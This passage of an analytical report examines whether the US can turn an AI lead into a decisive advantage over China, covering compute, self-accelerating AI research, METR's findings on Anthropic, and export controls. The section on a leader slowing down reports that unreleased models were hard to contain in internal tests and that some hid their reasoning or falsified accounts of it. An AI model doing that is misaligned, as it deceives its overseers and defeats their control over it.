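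Developers know how to train one model across several sites, but the model may learn less from each computing operation because the sites work from slightly different versions of it. Using ten sites with identical chips would already be hard, and using hundreds of small data centres with different owners, chips and connections would be much harder.

Other work suits scattered chips better. Thousands of copies of a finished model can run in different cities without exchanging much data, and much of post-training can be spread out too. K3.1 Pro's improvement over K3 shows how much a developer can gain from post-training. A government that wanted better hacking tools might therefore get more from pooling chips to improve an existing model than from pretraining a new one.

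The effect on civilian users depends on which chips the government takes. ChinaTalk estimates that China needs about 431,000 H100e to serve users and 128,000 to train models. If the government took 100,000 H100e from the chips that serve users, it would remove almost a quarter of that capacity. If it took them from the training chips instead, most other training would stop until the project ended.

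But ChinaTalk also assumes that only 20% of China's chips are in use at any moment. If that is right, the government could requisition 100,000 H100e of idle chips with very little disruption. Lin's account suggests a shortage instead, though both could be true if the leading developers have too few chips while other owners have too many. The government would have to locate the idle chips before it could requisition them.

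### What a democracy could requisition

Democratic governments can also direct private industry, within tighter legal limits. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, US presidents have required companies to fill defence orders before private ones. Courts can stop a president who goes further. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills on his own authority, even during the Korean War. The US Constitution also requires the government to pay for property it takes.

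The United States would have much less need to seize computing power. If it bought or commandeered 5% of the compute in the country, it would have about 720,000 H100e. China would have to take 40% of its own chips to match that. One American site, Colossus 2, has more than ten times the computing capacity of the 100,000-chip cluster described above, and its chips are already linked.

China's stronger powers over companies therefore make up for only a small part of its compute shortage. These powers would matter more against a democracy with few chips of its own. Countries other than the United States and China have about 18% of the world's AI compute in total, and American companies own much of it.

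### Where a few months' lag matters

A lag matters most when the side that is ahead can use the time to prepare. The AISI found that the best open-weight models in its tests trailed closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. If an American company uses the newest model to find a flaw in its software and repairs it within three months, a rival that finds the same flaw after four months is too late. But if a power company takes a year to install the repair, the rival has eight months to exploit the flaw. Some old equipment can't be updated at all, so a rival can exploit it whenever its models become capable enough.

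The same is true when two armies use AI against each other. A planning system that was excellent six months ago may lose to a newer one that can predict its moves, but a drone that can recognise a truck is useful even if the enemy's drones are better. The PLA's own delays may matter as much as the lag in models, since its suppliers usually had three to six months to deliver. The PLA laboratory that asked for 16 H100s planned to use models with 70 billion and 32 billion parameters, although DeepSeek had released one with 671 billion five months earlier.

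Surveillance depends least on keeping up with the United States. A government that wants to find critics among its own citizens needs a model that understands their messages, and a better American model does not protect them. Keeping up also matters less in weapons research if the weapon works against existing defences, though a lead of some months could give the leading country time to develop a vaccine or another countermeasure.

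The number of chips matters more than a few months' lag in AI models when a country wants a workforce of agents across its whole economy. If Chinese companies received the best American model tomorrow, they would still have only about a fifth of the American computing power to run it on.

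## Whether a lead can grow until the rival's hardware no longer matters

A lead of months could become much more valuable if AI takes over AI research. A country with more compute could run more AI researchers, and the better algorithms they found would improve the next generation of AI researchers. An eight-month lead could then be worth a decade of ordinary progress. China's chips would still work, but they might no longer help it compete with the United States.

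### The feedback loop

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three stages:

1. Better models do more and better research work.
2. That work adds to the total research effort, which also includes compute for experiments.
3. The larger effort produces better models.

The loop speeds up only if the three stages together are strong enough. A formula in Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, helps to show when that happens:

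growth rate of A ∝ A^(−β) × (E^(1−α) × L^α)^λ

- A is the efficiency of the algorithms.
- E is the compute available for experiments.
- L is research labour.
- α is the importance of labour relative to experiments.
- λ is how much a larger research effort speeds up progress.
- β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

With human researchers, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. With AI researchers, L grows with A, because algorithms that are twice as efficient can run about twice as many researchers on the same chips. The formula then becomes:

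growth rate of A ∝ A^(αλ − β) × E^((1−α)λ)

If αλ is greater than β, progress keeps accelerating even if nobody adds chips, which researchers call a software intelligence explosion. If αλ is smaller than β, progress slows down unless the compute for experiments keeps growing. Whitfill and colleagues assume in their main model that compute is the only input (α = 0), which rules out an explosion.

Suppose China's lag stays at eight months, which is within the range estimated earlier. The gap in capability is then whatever the leader achieved in its last eight months:

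| Leader's pace, compared with the past | What an eight-month lead is worth at the old pace |
|---|---|
| Same | 8 months |
| 2 times | 16 months |
| 3 times | 2 years |
| 10 times | 6.7 years |
| 25 times | 16.7 years |

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that once AI has fully automated AI research, there is about a 60% chance of more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years of progress in that time.

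Explosive algorithmic progress would eventually end, because better algorithms can only get so much out of a given set of chips. The leader would then slow down while the rival was still improving quickly, and the gap would shrink until it reflected only their difference in compute. A very large lead might therefore be temporary, and the leader would have to use it before it shrank.

### Evidence that the loop has begun

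Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's research and development its model Claude does. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervised. Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own, but it was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it.

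*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic built an index of how far its AI research and development is automated. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records for July and grouped them into categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation, so the company's model graded itself. The index also measures who does the work, not how much faster it gets done.

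Staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a main estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analysis choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

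If the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why:

1. Progress comes from both larger training runs and better algorithms. If each normally contributes half and the growth of training runs stays the same, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
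2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments doesn't speed up, labour must increase by the square of that number, or four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's employees informally report a roughly 12-fold gain. This is hard to reconcile with the 26% figure unless AI also saves a lot of time on tasks that people still lead. If a quarter of the work took no human time, people would still have to do the rest more than seven times as fast to reach a tenfold gain.

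METR also measures the "time horizon" of models working on their own. This is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks whose answers a computer or person can check.

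The trend is more certain than the 27-hour estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a consistent error in those times could shift the horizon by a factor of 2.3, to 12 or 62 hours.

Research also requires judgement, which is harder to test and which models are worse at. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But models' judgement is improving too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal Anthropic experiment on choosing the next step at difficult points in real research. Claude did at least as well as the human researcher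 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

Public tests don't show the growing Chinese lag we would expect if the loop were already pulling American companies ahead. Most of the lags measured in 2026 were shorter than the average for the previous three years. If American progress sped up while the lag stayed the same, Chinese progress must have sped up too, perhaps through distillation. The tests could still miss a gap that opened in late 2026, because they leave out the strongest American models.

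### Why one group of forecasters expects the United States to win

*AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes AI automating AI research within a few years. In it, China stays three to six months behind through 2028 and never fully catches up.

Its first reason is compute. It estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15%, and expected little change through 2027. Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much on chips as American companies and paying about 60% more for the same computing power, so American companies were adding more than six times as much compute.

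China could make up for some of this by concentrating its chips. In the scenario, it puts 10% of the world's compute into one national project, while the leading American company has 15% to 20%. This split is generous to China. By ChinaTalk's count, only about 9% of the world's compute was inside the country in April 2026, so China could not reach 10% even by taking every chip there. Google already holds about a quarter of the world's compute, though it uses much of that for other things.

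The group also argues that algorithms leak too quickly for either country to stay far ahead through better methods alone, which leaves compute as the main difference.

The group also thinks China's large supply of researchers will not make up for fewer chips. In its model, a research workforce 1,000 times larger, with every member as good as the best humans, makes progress only 25 times faster because experiments become the bottleneck. The group therefore dismisses a two- to fourfold Chinese advantage in talent, which goes a little too far. If the same relationship holds for smaller numbers, four times the talent would nearly double the speed of research, though the advantage would disappear once AI did most of the research.

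The group says China will be in a strong position if the explosion comes in the 2030s, because it can build power plants faster and may by then be making large numbers of its own chips. If export controls are weakly enforced, the group expects significant Chinese chip production in the early 2030s. Epoch AI's forecast suggests that China may still not have caught up by then, since Huawei's output in 2030 would be at most 18% of Nvidia's in 2028.

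The group's newer forecasts put the explosion well before then. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define this as AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the forecaster among them who expected a superhuman AI researcher soonest had given only a 50% chance of one before 2029.

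METR's report was the main reason for the change. The group calculated that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast, though the chance of this had been less than 4% under even the most aggressive version of its own model. Simple projections of recent trends gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. These projections are not independent, because several start from Anthropic's internal figures.

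The group's earlier predictions also had AI progressing faster than it did. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% of the pace in the scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Davidson accepts that AI will automate research sooner than he had thought, but writes that whether an explosion follows "still could go either way".

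### Experiments as a bottleneck

More AI researchers cannot shorten a training run that takes 100 days. They can design a smaller test, but some methods look useless until somebody tries them on a large model. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs. Its inventor tested it in 2019 on small models, where memory was not a problem, and its value became clear only as models grew.

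This fits the earlier evidence that the biggest efficiency gains depend on scale. Josephson estimates that scale-dependent methods account for perhaps 99% of the total gain, though the team studied only pre-training and didn't test the largest advances directly. Three improvements that work at any scale cut the compute needed by a factor of only about 3.5 when the team added them all to a small version of GPT-2.

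Davidson has argued that researchers can predict large-scale results from smaller experiments. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may use dozens or hundreds of H100s. This helps explain why American companies can keep finding new methods, but it also applies to China. DeepSeek and its parent company had the equivalent of about 28,000 H100s, enough for many tests of that size. A chip shortage mainly limits how many ideas Chinese researchers can test, rather than whether they can test any.

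Even so, automation makes the shortage more serious. Suppose labour and experiments matter equally, and China has a fifth of the American compute:

- With equally large teams of human researchers, China's research effort is √(1 × 1/5), or 45% of the American one.
- With AI researchers, China can run only a fifth as many, so its effort is √(1/5 × 1/5), or 20%.

Growth in compute also matters. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, the growth rate of a country's time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of its compute. World AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year, while Chinese factories were on course to add about 60% to the compute inside China in 2026. If American compute grew at the world rate and the American time horizon doubled every 3.6 months, the Chinese horizon would double about every nine months. After a year, the American horizon would have grown tenfold and the Chinese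 horizon two and a half times.

This calculation assumes that China learns nothing from American companies, so it overstates the difference. Under the same model, a rival whose compute grew as quickly as the leader's would stay a constant distance behind, however small its share.

So far, limited compute has not stopped the acceleration at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns. Davidson takes the doubling of speed as evidence against the view that more labour is useless without more compute, but he thinks a bottleneck could still appear later as labour keeps growing faster than compute.

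### Leaks

If Chinese companies could learn each new method within a few months, American companies would find it hard to build a lead of many years. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company built a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. China would then have AI researchers as good as the American ones but fewer chips to run them on, so its research effort would be closer to the 20% in the example above than to equality.

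Automating research may make some leaks less likely, because a company that uses AIs as researchers has fewer people whom a rival can hire. Companies also guard what they learn about automation. Anthropic told METR that it redacted information from a report because it could speed up other developers. But the AI Futures Project warns that very strict security also slows the leader, for example because researchers would quit if they had to work on an isolated military base.

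Faster progress also helps the leader. If progress runs at ten times the old rate, a method that reaches China after six months is as outdated as a five-year-old method used to be. The method still helps China build a model as good as the American one from six months earlier, which is what matters for absolute capability.

### A leader that slows down

The leader may also have to stop because it can't control its own systems. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies, who said that unreleased models were far more powerful than public ones and had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some of these models reportedly hid their reasoning or gave false accounts of it. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to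 stop training new models.

If American companies keep training but stop releasing their best models, their lead grows, because they continue to improve while China loses a source of training data. If they stop training, China catches up, and a six-month pause would reduce an eight-month lead to two months, assuming China kept its pace.

OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had already delayed pre-training of a recent model to improve security. Neither company has announced a general halt.

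The United States could not use a lead it gained by racing ahead with a system that doesn't do what its makers want. Lifland and colleagues say companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher reliably follow their intentions, and that it would be extremely dangerous to let such a system improve itself.

### Turning a lead into a rival's loss

The AI Futures Project explains who is likely to lead, but leading is not enough for what strategists call a decisive advantage, a lead so large that nobody can resist the leader. China could keep using its chips even if the United States had a better model. To gain a decisive advantage, the United States would have to disable those chips, force China to give them up, or make them useless in every contest that matters.

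A cyberattack could shut down power and cooling or corrupt the software that controls the chips. But China could disconnect its most important data centres from outside networks, and local companies already repair Nvidia chips. Even if an attack permanently destroyed 90% of the 1.8 million H100e in China, 180,000 would be left. If enough of those were suitable and China could bring them together, it could still complete a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations in about two months. The United States would have to keep attacking and stop China from making or smuggling in replacements.

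The US military could destroy China's data centres with missiles today, without advanced AI. The risk of war with a nuclear-armed country is the main deterrent. Superior AI would therefore have to remove the threat of retaliation, which would mean finding China's missile submarines and mobile launchers, destroying almost all of them at once, and intercepting any missiles that survived.

China had roughly 600 nuclear warheads in 2025, by outside estimates. Even if an attack and missile defences stopped 99% of them, six would get through. American leaders would also have to trust a plan that nobody could fully rehearse. AI might design the necessary sensors and interceptors in days, but factories would have to build thousands of them, and the military would have to test and deploy them. This would probably take years unless AI also transformed manufacturing. In that time, China could build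 more warheads, hide them better or sabotage the American project.

Threats face the same problem. China would have little reason to surrender its chips to a country that it could still destroy.

The United States could more easily make Chinese AI useless in direct contests, such as hacking, battlefield planning and competing for customers abroad. China could still use AI where keeping up matters less, above all for surveillance at home.

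Each of the following conclusions needs different premises:

| Conclusion | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| The American lead in capability grows | AI speeds up American research more than Chinese research, or the lag stays the same while both speed up. American companies keep going. |
| It grows explosively without new chips | AI researchers more than make up for limited experiments and for ideas getting harder to find (αλ > β). |
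| The United States gains this lead, and China does not | AI automates research before China has enough of its own chips, and China can't steal or copy the results fast enough to catch up. |
| China loses most direct contests | The United States controls its AI and can put better defences and weapons into use before China catches up. |
| China loses its AI capacity | The United States can also destroy or seize the chips, block replacements, and prevent or survive nuclear retaliation. |

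There is good evidence that AI has started to speed up research at one American company. It is uncertain whether this will become an intelligence explosion, and even then, making China's hardware irrelevant would also require military abilities that no country is known to have. Even a very fast intelligence explosion in the United States would therefore probably leave China with working AI systems, though China could be unable to compete.

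## What export controls can and cannot change

Export controls are the main US policy for keeping China behind in AI. They reduce the number of new chips that reach Chinese companies and slow the growth of China's own chip production. They also raise the price of computing power, more than sixfold for a company that has to buy Huawei's 950DT instead of Nvidia's B300.

Export controls can take away the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, which the US government began to restrict in November 2026. They do not remove the chips already in China or the methods its researchers know.

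### Four points of control

The US government can restrict finished chips, the memory and tools used to make them, remote access to chips in other countries, and the outputs of American AI models.

| Point of control | What it limits | How soon it works | Main ways round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished chips | New foreign hardware in China | Months | Smuggling, early stockpiling, chips designed to fall just below the limit |
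| Memory and chipmaking tools | China's own production | Years | Stockpiles, smuggled memory, chips that need less memory |
| Remote access | Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad | Months | Shell companies, small contracts, data centres inside the United States |
| Model outputs | What Chinese developers learn from American models | Weeks | Intermediaries, shared accounts |

The controls on finished chips depend on where the buyer is headquartered as well as where the chips are going. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026) clarifies that companies headquartered in China need a licence even for chips they want to use in another country, a requirement that dates from November 2023. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia therefore could not buy H100s without a licence, but it could rent them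 from someone else.

Controls on memory and chipmaking tools make the controls on finished chips more effective. If Chinese chipmakers could freely buy equipment, a ban on Nvidia's chips would give them a protected market that they could supply themselves. The December 2024 rule, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), limits their access to this equipment and to memory. But it works slowly, because Chinese companies had already stockpiled enough memory for more than a year of production.

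Of the four, only remote access gives export controls a way to take away a lot of computing power that Chinese companies already use. A data centre in Johor can end a Chinese company's contract, but the US government can't switch off servers that are already in China.

Restrictions on model outputs reduce what Chinese developers can learn from American models, which slows the yearly fall in the compute they need. The restrictions do not change how many chips China has.

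### The rule of November 2026

For years, Chinese companies could legally get around the chip controls by renting computing power. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that export rules did not apply to providing computing power through the cloud. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in a Malaysian data centre that Nvidia was not allowed to sell to it.

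In November 2026 BIS announced that it was bringing remote access into line with its rules on physical shipments. The new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026), took effect on 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to any overseas data centre if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries are on the embargo list, including Iran and North Korea (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

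The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's summary. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

990 × 16 = 15,840 TPP per H100

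12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 760 H100s

A cluster of 760 H100s would need about five months to repeat the training run for DeepSeek's V3 and nearly three years to repeat the one for Moonshot's Kimi K3. A licensing threshold of that size is therefore low enough to rule out training a leading model at one site without a licence.

A Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts of computing power in many places. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds together data centres that share resources over a network, so a provider cannot avoid the controls by dividing one large cluster into several small ones. Replacing all of the roughly 1 million H100e that Chinese companies rented in early 2026 would take more than 1,300 unconnected data centres, which is not practical. But small contracts could provide useful capacity for inference and post-training, which work well on scattered chips.

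The rule allows exceptions. BIS will consider applications case by case, and it exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for social media users. The exemption matters to ByteDance, TikTok's owner, which runs a very large recommender system. It may be hard to police because chips used to recommend videos can also train language models.

Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one risk losing access to future exports.

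BIS also made three other changes:

- Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. An American cloud provider in Malaysia can therefore keep expanding more easily than a Malaysian one.
- Chip factories already had to presume that an advanced chip was a controlled AI chip unless they could show otherwise. BIS has now removed some of the ways to show this for designers in restricted countries. This makes it harder to repeat what Huawei did when it obtained almost 3 million dies from TSMC through another company.
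- BIS formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which it had never enforced.

The AI Diffusion Rule, set out in BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, would have gone further than the new rule in some ways, because it covered the weights of some advanced models as well as chips. It would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Developers of open-weight models would not have needed one. The repeal removes this control, so current policy restricts computing power much more than the models themselves.

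### First effects and pending bills

The rule affected investment plans within days. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back*, report that Tencent warned investors it might need longer to develop a future version of its Hunyuan model. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said, "It sets everyone back in China." Alibaba's chief executive said the company might reduce its long-term target for building data centres. Bankers stopped work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that was going to serve ByteDance.

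Suppliers also became more cautious. According to press reports cited by Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries on the new list. Dell and Supermicro told customers there they could not deliver servers already on order, and some data centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. If these reports are right, companies went further than required by the rule, which allows licensed sales and exempts American-owned buyers.

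This evidence concerns new capacity. Nobody will know how much existing capacity Chinese companies lose until the February deadline passes and BIS decides which licences to grant. An analyst quoted by Kok and colleagues estimates that overseas data centres supply about 30% of the computing power available to Chinese companies, compared with 37% in ChinaTalk's count.

The effect on growth could be larger. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected China's rented compute to grow by 1.8 million H100 equivalents in 2027. ChinaTalk counted the same amount inside the whole country in April 2026.

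The loss will hurt some Chinese developers more than others. Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu own data centres in China, while Moonshot and MiniMax may have to rent from these rivals. That could especially hurt China's position in open-weight models, because Moonshot makes the strongest one.

The November rule leaves a large gap inside the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can legally build a data centre there and use it from abroad. The chips never leave the country, so there is no export to license.

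Two bills could extend the controls. The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department explicit power over remote access, which could close a gap in the current rules. The MATCH Act would press allied countries to adopt US limits on chipmaking tools. Their support matters because Dutch and Japanese companies make many of the tools Chinese factories need. Neither bill had become law by early December 2026.

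### The H200 sales

The US government also tried relaxing one control while it was tightening others. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The following month BIS (2026) began considering applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, but Nvidia's newer B300 does not because its memory bandwidth is 8,000 gigabytes per second.

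As conditions of the permission, BIS capped sales to China at half the volume of the same product sold in the United States and required checks on who could use the chips remotely. The chips also had to pass through the United States, where the government collected a 25% tariff. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Washington approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

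Few of Nvidia's H200 chips reached China. In July, a US commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived in mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 by August. By November, several other large internet companies had similar amounts.

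Beijing was a major reason for the low numbers. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that each buyer's US licence was thought to allow up to 100,000 chips, but that most had to stay outside the mainland. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed H200s to China and had no plans to resume. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain why.

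Nvidia's sales figures are hard to reconcile with the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At about $18,000 per H100e, the price in the Supermicro smuggling case, that amount would buy only about 135,000 H200s. Nvidia may not have recorded the rest as sales by that date, or the two anonymous sources for the AsiaOne report may have overstated the number.

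The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more computing power that year than it could make in any year until at least 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI later forecast that Huawei would make only the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2028 unless it got more foreign memory, which makes the Council's estimate look cautious.

Three million chips divided equally among four companies would give each one 750,000. A company that put its whole share in one place would have had almost three times the computing capacity of the largest data centre operating when the Council made its estimate. In 100 days, that cluster could perform about 2.3 × 10^27 operations, more than four times what xAI used for Grok 4.

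Actual deliveries were far smaller than in the Council's scenario. If all ten approved companies received 10,000 chips each, the total would be 100,000, or about 3% of that scenario. But 10,000 H200s are enough to repeat Kimi K3's pre-training in about 80 days, so a delivery that adds very little to national compute can still be enough to train a strong model.

Beijing limited imports, so neither side's main prediction about relaxing the controls came true. Supporters of the controls had warned that relaxing them would greatly increase Chinese computing power, and opponents had hoped that sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology.

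### The case for controls

Supporters of export controls argue that chips are the one part of AI in which the United States has a large advantage. The Council on Foreign Relations judges that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. This probably overstates China's position in algorithms, since its best models are still some months behind. But if the judgment is roughly right, selling China more chips would remove its main constraint.

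Chinese developers' complaints about scarce compute are some of the best evidence that the controls hurt them. DeepSeek repeated the complaint in a technical paper in December 2025, and Tencent gave its warning about Hunyuan on an earnings call, where a company has good reason not to exaggerate bad news. Controls may also discourage investment. American cloud companies were spending seven times as much on AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, a gap the Council attributes mainly to China's shortage of chips.

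CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* sets a less ambitious goal for export controls, which is to raise the cost of competing until a country can no longer keep up with a mixture of smuggled, weakened and home-made chips. By that standard, the national total matters less than whether China can gather enough chips for one leading laboratory. CSIS thought China could already match a cluster of 100,000 chips and might later match one of 300,000 to 500,000. It expected the mixture to fall short by around 2030, when training one leading model might take millions of chips.

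That argument works for a race to build the best model first, but less well for matching a capability that already exists. If training a leading model takes the equivalent of 2 million H100 chips in 2030, and the number needed falls sixfold each year, a Chinese developer could match that model with about 56,000 in 2032. CSIS recognises this problem and suggests that China will look for more efficient algorithms to make the controls less relevant.

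Controls therefore buy time, which is worth most where the United States uses it to prepare, for example by repairing vulnerable software.

### The case against controls

Opponents say the controls push China to replace American chips sooner. Nvidia had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025, according to an analyst quoted by Kok and colleagues, so Chinese chipmakers have a lot to gain if it leaves. Each new restriction gives Chinese customers a reason to rewrite their software for Huawei's chips, and revenue from those chips helps pay for new factories.

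But more demand does not quickly produce more chips. China's leading manufacturer, SMIC, is running at 98% of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the newest chips. Even if every Chinese company wanted to buy from Huawei, memory and advanced tools would still be in short supply. The substitution argument is therefore much stronger against controls on finished chips alone than against controls that also cover tools and memory.

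The H200 episode also suggests that China would try to replace American chips even without new restrictions, since Beijing limited imports after Washington had allowed them. Opponents of the controls can reply that Beijing learned from earlier bans not to rely on American suppliers. Tan Kong Yam, an economist in Singapore, made a similar point after Huang temporarily lost his job at Nvidia, saying that China could not depend on the goodwill of individual American executives. If the opponents are right, lifting the controls now would not undo much of the damage.

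Lost sales are a more direct cost. In April, Huang called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). China accounted for 20% to 25% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. However, the Council on Foreign Relations notes that Nvidia can barely meet American demand. It can therefore sell much of its production to other buyers, so the controls cost it less than the size of the Chinese market suggests. That cost would rise if demand elsewhere weakened.

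The third objection is that countries will turn to Chinese technology if American chips become hard to buy. The new licences for Brazil and the Southeast Asian countries make this more likely, because a local company may prefer a weaker chip that it is sure to get. So far China has had little hardware to offer. The Council found no evidence of a large AI cluster outside China that a Chinese company both owned and operated, and Chinese chipmakers cannot meet demand at home.

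Export controls do not prevent foreign companies from using Chinese models, since these companies already run them on American chips. A shortage of chips may even encourage Chinese developers to release their models' weights, because it limits how many customers they can serve themselves.

### China's controls on its own AI technology

On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own export restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. According to an AsiaOne report that month, a company would need a licence to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to offer access to it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft would exempt technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and simplify licensing for open-source exports.

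The commerce ministry said most Chinese AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk reported that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

Like the American controls, these cannot undo past exports, such as the downloads of Kimi K3. If applied strictly, the rules could slow the spread of Chinese AI abroad, which would weaken one of the arguments against US controls. They could also make it harder for Chinese companies to use rented chips. A company that wanted to run a restricted model in Malaysia might need permission from Washington for the chips and from Beijing for the model.

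### Which aims controls can serve

The delay formula gives a rough idea of how much each change in chip supply would affect the lag. If China's largest training runs grow or shrink in proportion to its total compute, then:

change in lag = ln(old compute ÷ new compute) ÷ ln(a)

The table starts from ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100e, uses 6 to 10 for *a* (the yearly fall in the compute requirement), and leaves American compute unchanged.

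| Change | China's total (H100e) | Effect on total capacity | Effect on the lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loses all rented chips | 1.8 million | 36% less | 2 to 3 months longer |
| Receives 100,000 H200s | 2.9 million | 4% more | About a week shorter |
| Receives the 600,000 reported in Hong Kong | 3.4 million | 21% more | About a month shorter |
| Receives 3 million H200s | 5.8 million | 107% more | 4 to 5 months shorter |

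Controls can therefore lengthen the lag, but even a large cut in the number of chips would lengthen it only modestly. The formula could understate the effect on a developer that rents most of its compute, because the developer might have to stop training until it found replacements. It could overstate the effect if the government gave the remaining chips to the leading laboratories.

Restricting what Chinese developers learn from American ones could matter more. In the earlier example, slower learning added a year to the time China needed to close a tenfold gap, far more than any change in the table would add. But this kind of restriction is also the hardest to enforce.

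Export controls are better at limiting scale. A country that loses 36% of its chips can run 36% fewer copies of the same model. Better algorithms do not restore its position relative to the United States, because American companies can use them too.

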